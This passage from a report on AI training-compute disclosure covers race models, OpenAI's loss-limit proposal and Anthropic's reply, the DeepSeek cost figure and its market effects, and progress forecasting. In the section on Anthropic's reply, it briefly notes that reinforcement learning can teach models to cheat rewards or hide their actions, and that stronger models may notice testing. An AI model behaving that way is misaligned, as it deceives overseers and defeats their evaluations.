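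The paper illustrates this with historical races. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States couldn't check this, believed it was far behind and rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Secrecy made this race worse because the Americans overestimated their rival. A public demonstration by a close rival can also speed up a race. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme that he had allowed to drift.

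These cases make the mechanism believable but don't test the model, since other explanations fit them too. Khrushchev's boast also differs from a published measurement because it made the Soviet Union look strong without giving the Americans any way to find out that it wasn't. An AI executive who hints at an extraordinary unreleased model without giving figures puts competitors in a similar position.

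Models of this kind also differ on what a large lead does. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a bigger lead always allows more caution. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite another model in which a bigger gap increases the risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of when states use a technology before they have made it safe, finds that a moderately hostile laggard holds back from doing so unless it catches up with the leader. If the most hostile rivals take risks when they are far behind, publishing figures that show a large lead could be dangerous too.

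### Where the assumptions may fail

Both models assume a single winner. AI companies release new models every few months, several of them earn money at once, and a company that loses one round can lead the next. That lowers the stakes of each round. But a careless company can cause a disaster without being first. To account for this, Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model so that the loser's precautions also affected the risk. Each side then had less reason to take precautions that protected both. When neither side knew its capability, enmity was 1 and both contributed equally to the risk, their safety levels fell by up to half.

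The two papers' models also treat capability as fixed, so nobody can improve by reading what a rival has published. This assumption fits a compute total or a loss curve better than a description of a training method. Even a compute total isn't the same as *c*, since a company with better methods can reach the same capability with less compute. Pretraining loss is closer to *c*, but competitors can already learn a lot about capability by testing released AI systems. The papers are therefore most relevant to figures about systems that a company hasn't released.

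Neither basic model lets the competitors reach an agreement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on a single Saturday in September 2026, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development. According to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026), OpenAI said the three companies had already been working together for several weeks. These statements aren't binding, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) lists competition with China, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

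An outside regulator could also lower the risk. In the race between teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, public knowledge produced an 80% risk of disaster. A rule requiring a safety level of at least 0.8 would reduce that to 20% or less, however much the teams knew about each other. The regulator would need to measure safety, which is far harder in a real AI system than in a mathematical model. Amodei has proposed legislation that would include testing, audits and limits on the speed of AI development, with outside evaluators working inside each company.

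### Why restraint needs information

Suppose two equally capable teams with enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and the higher score always wins. Both end up taking no precautions, so disaster is certain and each gets 0. If both promised complete safety and kept their word, each would have an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. But a team that secretly lowered its safety to 0.9 would be sure to win, with an expected gain of 0.9. Neither can rely on the other's promise unless it can detect cheating early enough to respond.

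Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might keep their capabilities private in some circumstances, but added in a footnote that such secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach. They also recommended reducing enmity between teams by sharing discoveries or merging projects.

*The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models one such agreement. The weaker competitor promises not to pursue a dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries. Both sometimes do better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it, even if nobody enforces it. A leader that shares nothing therefore has less to offer in exchange for restraint.

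Most of the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*, however, comes from learning that a rival is equally capable, while the promise in the example concerns precautions. A company could help others verify its precautions by publishing its safety tests, without publishing anything about how strong its next model will be. Outsiders can use a loss curve to judge a model's strength, but not the care that went into it.

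### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve in November 2026, he proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross these limits until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as developing a replacement for today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then set a new limit and a new milestone. Published loss curves could help to check whether companies were keeping their promise.

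*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expected further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test data and said he did not know what they would be. A loss of 0.69 means the model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about one half. Pachocki also expected models at that level to be harder to audit and more likely to notice that someone was testing them.

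A company can stay under a fixed compute limit and still build a much stronger model if methods improve threefold in a year. A limit on loss covers pretraining improvements whether they come from more chips, better data or research by AI agents. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz therefore thought loss was a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one. The recent sharp acceleration in OpenAI's curve made the matter more urgent.

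To limit pre-training loss, the companies would first have to agree on how to measure it. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models break text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 1 in 4. The loss is 1.39 per token if the word is one token, but averages 0.69 if the word is split into two. A fixed limit would therefore stop Anthropic sooner than an equally capable competitor. Calculating loss per character on a shared set of documents would remove this distortion, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think an outside body could create such a set fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

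### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December, twelve days after Pachocki's post, and included Anthropic's loss curve. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but had three objections to using loss as a limit.

His first objection was that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. The differences among OpenAI's models were larger:

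| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. This is strong evidence against relying on loss alone. It doesn't refute Pachocki's full proposal, which also called for "other measurements". He had himself named advances outside pretraining as a difficulty.

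Kaplan also objected that a company could change its reported loss by changing how it organised training or formatted the test. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. It would give the correct token a probability of zero whenever a text contained a Z, so its loss on that text would be infinite, yet it might be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but they might find it harder to say whether an unusual tokeniser or training objective was cheating.

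The remaining objection was that limiting pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning often rewards a model for achieving a result, and the model may learn to get the reward by cheating or hiding what it is doing. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train.

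Larsen and colleagues worry about that too. If companies keep improving their methods but can't use them in a large pretraining run, the unused improvements accumulate. A company that later broke the agreement, or anyone who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. Competitors would then be in much the position that *Racing to the Precipice* warns about, because companies waiting at the same limit would know they were level. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a reasonable outside body judges compliance, because the delay would be useful and the companies could improve the rules later. They would prefer a version that also restricted new pretraining methods.

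Kaplan wanted to combine several measures instead of using a single number: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI was speeding up AI research. A combination would be harder to game, but companies would have to agree on more measurements, and a company near one limit could argue that another mattered more. Kaplan also said that Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others.

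The exchange is modest evidence that disclosure can help. Kaplan used OpenAI's published losses to show where OpenAI's proposed limit would fail, which he couldn't have done as precisely if OpenAI had kept them secret. Commentators such as Mowshowitz had also called on Anthropic to publish its own curve, and it did so within days. But both companies had already said they wanted to slow down, and a few weeks is too short to tell whether any competitor sped up in response.

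### When the theory supports secrecy or disclosure

In the two models, the case for secrecy is strongest when a few hostile competitors are closely matched, small advantages reliably decide the winner, and nobody can make or enforce an agreement. A company that reveals the strength of an unreleased AI model may then frighten its rivals into taking risks. Disclosure looks better when luck matters more, when competitors overestimate one another, or when they can use the figures to keep an agreement.

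Frontier AI is a mixed case. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology builds on an existing one and its developers expect rapid progress. Both conditions hold for large language models, which favours secrecy. But the leading companies already know roughly how close they are from testing each other's products, so much of the harm that the race models predict from public knowledge has already happened. Publishing the compute or loss of a released model adds little to that harm. Figures for unreleased models are more sensitive, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham note that OpenAI's chart included one such model.

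In theory, the case for publishing these sensitive figures is strongest under an agreement in which every company reports comparable numbers at about the same time and an outside body checks them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) starts its plan for a slowdown with audited reports of how companies use their compute. Amodei considers giving outside evaluators employee-like access the key step in verifying any promise to go slower. These evaluators could confirm some promises without publishing the underlying figures.

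By early December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had published their curves without agreeing on a limit, a test set or a judge. Each could see how fast the other was improving, but neither was obliged to slow down in return.

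## What happened when DeepSeek published its training cost

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost more than $589 billion in market value, a record for a single stock, according to TheStreet Pro. The cost figure featured heavily in accounts of the fall, but by then DeepSeek had also released a stronger model and a popular app, and had set very low prices.

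### The figure in the V3 report

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that bought 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) itemises the chip time:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
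| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 per GPU hour was an assumed rental price. Directly below the total, DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excluded salaries. Anyone who read the whole paragraph could see that $5.576 million was the price of renting chips for one successful run.

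### Checking the hours

DeepSeek also published the size of the model and of its training data, so outsiders could test the figure. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining come to about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second. Epoch AI put an H800's peak at 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second for the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used in much of the run, which means the chips averaged about 23% of that peak.

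Based on DeepSeek's reported hours, its chips ran at a lower share of their peak speed than the 30 to 50% typical of large runs. If DeepSeek had understated its hours, its chips would have appeared suspiciously fast. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and thought it was more puzzling that the run had cost so much. It attributed the high cost to traffic between chips. Each token needed parameters stored on several different chips, and by a pessimistic estimate, a single step of that traffic would have taken 11 days of the 55-day run if DeepSeek had not found ways to reduce it.

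*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used slightly different assumptions and estimated 2.5 million GPU hours, about 10% below the reported total. Its cost estimate was $2.9 million, roughly half of DeepSeek's, because it implies a lower price of about $1.16 an hour. The figure for GPU hours is therefore more certain than the figure for cost.

These checks can't prove that DeepSeek told the truth. Amodei noted in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can verify a model's size once its weights are public, but not how many tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek had reported half the tokens and half the hours it actually used, the implied chip speed would have been the same. Still, a false figure would have had to be consistent with several others, and few American companies had published enough for anyone to attempt such a check.

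### From December to 27 January

Specialists noticed V3 immediately. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had, and that V3 was the real innovation. Most investors did not react until after DeepSeek released R1, its answer to OpenAI's o1, on 20 January. Anyone could download R1, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with OpenAI's $60 for o1. The R1 paper gave no training cost. The famous $5.6 million figure was for V3, the earlier model from which DeepSeek built R1.

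DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American chart on Sunday 26 January. The next day, Nvidia's shares fell 17.0%, an index of chip companies fell 9.1% and the S&P 500 fell 1.5% (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Utilities also fell (Hansen and Alpert, 2025, *AI Stock Rout*), presumably because investors had expected data centres to buy a lot of electricity. Some large buyers of chips rose, with Meta up 1.9% and Amazon up 0.2%.

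This pattern fits the reasoning that if a company can train a leading model so cheaply, the industry will need fewer chips. Companies that sell chips would lose, and companies that buy them to offer AI services might gain.

### Did the cost figure cause the fall?

The V3 report had been public for a month, so anyone who followed the field must already have known the training cost figure. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which studies share prices around major AI releases, lists V3, R1 and the market's recognition of R1 on 27 January as three separate events. Something that happened between the V3 report and 27 January must have made investors care about the figure.

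Commentators at the time disagreed about what caused the market reaction. Hansen and Alpert pointed to DeepSeek's claim that R1 could perform advanced tasks without the most advanced chips. A news report, *How Chinese AI company DeepSeek shook up US markets, by the numbers* (2025), stressed development "at a fraction of the cost". RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributed the reaction to both the reported training cost and R1's price.

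A later release helps to separate these explanations. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which also came close to the best American models but cost customers nearly as much and carried no claim of cheap training. Taboga compares the two market reactions:

| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
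| Chip company index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |

The broad market fell by the same amount both times, but Nvidia's stock fell far more in 2025, while Moonshot's Chinese competitors fell the most in 2026. Taboga attributes the first fall to news about how much computing power AI needs and the second to news of another strong supplier. That reading seems sensible, though the table gives raw price changes that are not corrected for other events. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and the July period also included renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in chip stocks.

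*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Google had released a reasoning model a month before R1. Google's model was cheaper to use and beat R1 on the few tests Google reported, but it caused no panic. A good, cheap reasoning model was therefore not enough to cause one. R1 was also Chinese, free to download and associated with a startling training cost, and we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered most.

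A more formal event study suggests that free access mattered. In the preliminary paper *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Zhao (2025) measured how American shares moved over the six trading days to 28 January, after adjusting for overall market movement and the usual differences between large and small companies and between cheap and expensive shares. AI providers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6%. Among other companies, the half whose managers had mentioned generative AI more often in earnings calls during 2023 and 2024 gained 1.2% relative to the rest, worth about $200 billion.

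The gain was larger for companies short of money and for those with more reason to worry about sending confidential data to an AI provider. Both kinds of company benefit from a model they can download and run themselves, whatever it cost to train. Zhao repeated the analysis with companies that had talked about tariffs and found no significant effect, which makes it less likely that President Trump's inauguration on 20 January explains the result. But Zhao treats the whole DeepSeek episode as one shock and doesn't isolate the effect of the cost figure.

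R1 and the app probably got investors' attention, and the V3 figure then helped turn their worry towards chipmakers. Withholding the figure might not have prevented the fall, because investors would still have seen a price 27 times lower than OpenAI's. They would also have had less information about DeepSeek's efficiency. Epoch AI thought the price gap mostly reflected OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's willingness to sell at close to cost, so price was a worse guide to efficiency than chip-hours.

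Investors who expected cheap training to reduce demand for chips have so far been wrong. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling" and argued that companies spend any savings on training better models. Early in 2025, the newsletter Obsolete noted that the shares were down only 1% for the month. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the period ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

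### Opposite lessons for export controls

On the day stocks fell, President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Debate in Washington soon turned to export controls, and both sides cited DeepSeek's efficiency.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) appeared two days later. It argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing engineers to get more out of limited computing power. Amodei instead concluded that efficient Chinese engineers made it more important to limit how many chips they could buy, because he expected the most powerful systems to need millions of chips even if each model became cheaper. He had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier, and his company competes with DeepSeek, but he accepted DeepSeek's cost figure in making this argument.

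Gregory Allen, a policy researcher, told Congress there was some merit to the claim that export controls had failed to hold back Chinese AI, but he rejected the claim that developers no longer needed large numbers of advanced chips.

In April the House Select Committee on China published a report on DeepSeek. The committee's announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), doesn't mention the training cost. It focuses on censorship, the handling of American users' data, copying from American models, and reports that DeepSeek had used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, some perhaps obtained in breach of export controls. The committee wanted wider and better-enforced controls, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. The Commerce Department was tightening limits on Nvidia's exports at about the same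 time, as the law firm Mintz (2025) noted, but the timing doesn't show that DeepSeek's cost figure influenced the decision.

The committee's figure of 60,000 chips and DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 can both be true, because a company can use about 3% of its chips for one run. Politicians who wanted to know how many chips China had acquired could not learn that from V3's training cost.

### What $5.6 million left out

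Some early critics thought the figure was false. Fortune (2025) reported on the day of the fall that Ted Mortonson, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, doubted that DeepSeek could have built its model with H800s and said he put little trust in Chinese companies' claims. Epoch AI's calculation is a good answer to that suspicion. Other critics accepted the number but objected to how people used it. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called it "misleading" because it omitted research and experiments, although DeepSeek had disclosed the omission in its own report.

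The corrections also misstated what the figure covered. Allen told Congress that the $5.576 million covered only pretraining, and Patel and colleagues also described it as the cost of the pretraining run. But DeepSeek's table also includes 119,000 GPU hours of training on longer texts and 5,000 GPU hours of later training. These stages account for little of the total cost, but if specialists could misread a table with four numbers in each row, it is not surprising that investors did too.

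Patel and colleagues tried to estimate DeepSeek's total spending. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, and estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and operating them cost $944 million. The server cost is nearly 290 times the reported cost of V3.

But $1.6 billion overstates the cost of V3, because the servers also ran High-Flyer's trading, handled customers' queries and trained other models, and they would remain useful for years. A fair figure for the whole project would lie somewhere between the published cost and $1.6 billion, and it would depend on difficult choices about how to divide shared costs. For example, V3's efficiency owes much to multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving method that took a team several months to develop and that DeepSeek first used in V2, in 2024. An accountant could charge all of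 that work to V2, split it between the two models or spread it over every model that later used the method.

Casper and colleagues' main example of a missing cost is that of the R1-series model DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason. The omission may have been fairly small, since DeepSeek later put the cost of building R1 from V3 at $294,000, about 5% of the V3 total. But the model that taught V3 was an earlier internal one, and DeepSeek hasn't said what it cost.

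### Nothing to compare it with

To judge how low DeepSeek's figure was, readers needed to know what an American company spent on the same thing. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what it had spent on training, so *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, compared V3's $5.5 million with the billions of dollars OpenAI had raised by the time it released GPT-4. That money also paid for staff, research and running ChatGPT.

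The available figures covered quite different things:

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | Chip time for V3's final training | DeepSeek |
| "A few $10M's" | Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amodei |
| $79 million | Computing power for GPT-4 | Stanford's estimate |
| "Much more" than $100 million | "Foundational model training" at OpenAI | OpenAI's chief executive |
| Over $500 million | DeepSeek's chips over its whole history | Patel and colleagues' estimate |
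| $1.6 billion | Servers shared by DeepSeek and High-Flyer | Patel and colleagues' estimate |

Depending on which rows they choose, readers can make DeepSeek look a few times cheaper than its American rivals or hundreds of times cheaper.

Amodei's essay helped a little by giving a rough cost for one American model, but he refused to give the exact number, which his main argument depends on. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year. V3 came out about a year after American companies had developed the models he compared it with, and he judged it to be about as good as those models would have been with half as much training. Ordinary progress would therefore have made it 4 × 2 = 8 times cheaper to train than those models, and Amodei concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best".

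That conclusion holds if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost less than about $45 million, which is eight times DeepSeek's figure. Amodei's "a few $10M's" could mean $20 million, which would make V3 less than four times cheaper and unremarkable, or $50 million, which would put V3 slightly ahead of the trend. Readers also don't know whether he counted the same things as DeepSeek. They therefore had to trust the chief executive of a competitor, whereas DeepSeek had published enough detail for outsiders to check its claim.

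The one better comparison was with Meta's Llama models, which Meta had released with enough information for outsiders to work out the compute. Epoch AI calculated that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had taken about twice as much compute as V3, though V3 did much better on tests, and attributed the difference to better methods at DeepSeek. This was an impressive achievement, but the gap was far smaller than the one between $6 million and billions.

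### The R1 figure repeats the problem

In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that added the training cost. DeepSeek reported 147,000 hours of H800 chip time: 101,000 to train R1-Zero, an experimental first version, 5,000 to create training examples, and 41,000 to train R1 itself. At $2 an hour, the total came to $294,000. The chip counts agree with these totals. For R1-Zero, 512 chips running for 198 hours give about 101,000 hours.

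Because DeepSeek published the figure late, outsiders' earlier estimates can be checked against it. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million, more than three times too high if DeepSeek's figure is right. The largest unknown was how many practice answers R1 had produced at each step of training, and Epoch AI had to use a value from one of DeepSeek's earlier papers. Patel and colleagues were further off. They thought DeepSeek had deliberately omitted R1's compute because it would have revealed that the company had more chips than it admitted, but the published run used a quarter as many chips as V3's. DeepSeek did acknowledge for the first time that it owned A100s, another restricted chip, and had used them for early experiments with a smaller model. The $294,000 doesn't include those experiments.

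Press coverage then repeated January's mistake. A Reuters story carried by CTV News reported that R1 had cost $294,000 to train, much less than American rivals, and cited for comparison the $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive had mentioned for foundational training. But the $294,000 covered only the cost of turning V3 into R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly added the roughly $6 million spent on V3, which raises the total about twentyfold.

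### A poor argument for silence

Supporters of secrecy could cite this case as evidence that publishing a training cost can intensify competition. The figure contributed to a market panic and gave American politicians a reason to talk about a race with China. The evidence that it intensified the race itself is weaker. American companies responded to DeepSeek with open models of their own, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, but they had more reason to respond to R1's popularity than to the cost figure in the V3 report. Nobody has shown that a developer cut its safety testing because of the $5.6 million figure. People also learned little from the figure about DeepSeek's strength, because they could already download V3 and test it.

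The case is much better evidence that cost figures mislead when companies have no common way of counting. DeepSeek stated what it had left out, but the number spread without the caveat. More careful wording from one company would probably not have changed that. If every large developer had separately reported the chip-hours of its final run, the total for the whole project, and its yearly research spending, a journalist could have compared V3's final run with GPT-4's. Casper and colleagues' itemised accounts would make this possible, although someone would still have to decide how to divide the cost of an invention like multi-head latent attention.

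A compute figure might also have caused less confusion than a dollar figure, because readers would be unlikely to mistake it for a company's entire budget. Training V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times what OpenAI reported for GPT-3 in 2020. Investors could not make the same comparison with GPT-4 because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's compute.

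## What outside forecasters lose when training figures are hidden

People who forecast AI progress have the same problem as those investors with almost every frontier model. They can test a new model as soon as it comes out, but without knowing its training compute, they can't tell how much of the improvement came from a larger training run and how much from algorithmic progress. They need to know this to judge how long the improvement can continue.

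### Dividing a gain between compute and methods

Forecasters often measure progress in "effective compute", the amount of compute a developer would have needed to build its new model with its old methods. The gain is the product of two others:

gain in effective compute = growth in training compute × gain in efficiency from better methods

Suppose a company's best model improves in one year as much as it would have from a hundredfold increase in compute alone. Outsiders who think the company used ten times as much compute will conclude that better methods made training ten times as efficient. If the company only doubled its compute, the efficiency gain was actually fiftyfold.

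Both accounts fit the past year, but they lead to different forecasts. Suppose an electricity shortage stops the company from increasing its compute, while its methods keep improving at the same rate. Progress, measured in doublings of effective compute, would slow by half on the first account and by only 15% on the second.

Bachler and colleagues pointed out that the time needed to build chip factories and power plants limits growth in compute much more than it limits improvements in methods. Engineers still need chips to test new methods, and Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But a company can run experiments on chips it already owns, so a halt in chip deliveries would probably hinder improvements in its methods less than growth in its training runs.

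Errors in compute estimates mislead forecasters most when the size of the error changes over time. Outsiders who overestimate every model's compute threefold still get the growth rate right. But if they assume a company's training runs are still growing after their size has leveled off, they overestimate growth and attribute progress to added compute when it came from better methods.

### Estimates from twofold to sixfold a year

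To estimate algorithmic progress, researchers can compare the compute used to train an older and a newer model of equal ability. If the newer model came out a year later and needed a third of the compute, better methods tripled training efficiency in that year. Old and new models have rarely been run on the same tests, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) uses models that were run on several tests to place all the tests and models on one scale. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

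Other estimates are lower. Aschenbrenner used threefold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper led by Ho, found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

The small experiments by Patel and Han imply even slower progress. They found that gains from data and from model design were mostly independent, so their factors of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to about 44 over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But they could test only public recipes and data, so their result leaves out any technique that a frontier developer kept to itself.

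Comparing finished models avoids that problem, since a model's scores reflect secret methods as well as published ones. But the comparison needs a compute figure for each model, and frontier developers withhold those figures. If the figure for the newer of two models is three times too high, an apparent sixfold efficiency gain is actually eighteenfold. Comparing many models partly cancels random errors, but not errors in the same direction.

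### Anthropic's training runs were smaller than outsiders thought

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's models had typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, one of the people who had to revise an estimate, explained the change in backslashN's LessWrong thread. He had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and 78 trillion tokens, or 120 tokens per parameter.

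After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov lowered the guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. The rule of thumb then gives

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

which is about a quarter of the earlier figure. Nesov had partly relied on the prices Anthropic charged and the profit margin it was likely to earn. To fit the same prices to a smaller model, Nesov now assumed that Anthropic's chips ran at a lower share of their peak speed when answering customers. So the public evidence was compatible with two training runs that differed fourfold, and anyone who used the larger one would have underrated Anthropic's methods by the same factor.

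Spending figures can mislead in the same way. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a forecaster took Amodei's "a few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mean $30 million, that would buy about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at the chip price and speed assumed earlier. Fourfold annual growth for two years would bring a training run to about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026, more than three times the limit that most of that year's Claude models stayed under. Much of the money went instead to chips for experiments, generating training data and serving customers.

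It isn't clear how much the correction should change estimates of past progress. Anthropic's limit covers models it released in 2026. If outsiders also overestimated earlier Claude models by a similar factor, their estimates of growth rates could still be about right.

Other developers' figures are still secret, even from Anthropic. IT之家 reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its peers do, but acknowledges that the company can't see their training data.

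### What the loss curves added

OpenAI's loss curve, published on 22 November, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Anthropic's curve, published on 4 December, uses different data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). The GPT-4 figure below comes from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others come from 机器之心.

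| | OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.91 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| Late 2026, released | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| November 2026, unreleased | Internal model | 0.732 | Internal model | 0.225 |

Until then, outsiders had argued over whether pretraining had stopped producing large gains. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's data as evidence that it had not. But OpenAI's loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5, so people who said pretraining had stalled at OpenAI were roughly right about those years. Any who expected the stall to last were wrong, because loss began to fall quickly in early 2026. Outsiders had no figures showing this until November.

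Loss has fallen 7.1 times as fast since February 2026 as it did before, based on rates that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured. 机器之心 reports that METR puts this factor between about 4 and 10. The speedup is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each further cut in loss takes a larger increase in compute, so the decline should slow.

The earlier, flat part of the curve may be inaccurate. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokeniser usually splits a text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its models improved more in 2023 and 2024 than the curve shows, and the later acceleration was less sharp.

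The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. AI systems were doing a growing share of AI research by 2026, which could explain it. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) proposed the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements and then used chips it already had for larger runs. OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as the combined result of two years of research. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. gw did not claim to know that this explanation was right, but thought METR should have treated it as the default.

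Anthropic's curve gives gw's account some support. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From April to November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year, which is 2.4 times as fast. Each rate comes from only two models, and the last model is unreleased. Still, if AI research assistants had sped up pretraining progress sevenfold across the industry, Anthropic's loss should have fallen faster than that. Some of OpenAI's jump was probably catching up. If most of it was, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once it has caught up.

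OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing the compute behind each point. Raschka wanted to see the same graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% between GPT-4o, which had a loss of 0.904, and GPT-6.2 Astra. The 2020 scaling law, which may not hold exactly for newer models, implies that a drop this large takes about 30 times as much compute if methods stay the same. If OpenAI used only three times as much, its pretraining methods became about ten times as efficient.

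### Davidson's request

Even a company that knows its own compute has to decide how to measure the gain from better methods, because some methods help little in a small training run and a lot in a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If a company discovers the design and then enlarges its runs, part of the gain it credits to the design comes from the extra compute.

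This affects forecasts of what will happen once AI systems do most AI research. Many models of that situation depend on a ratio:

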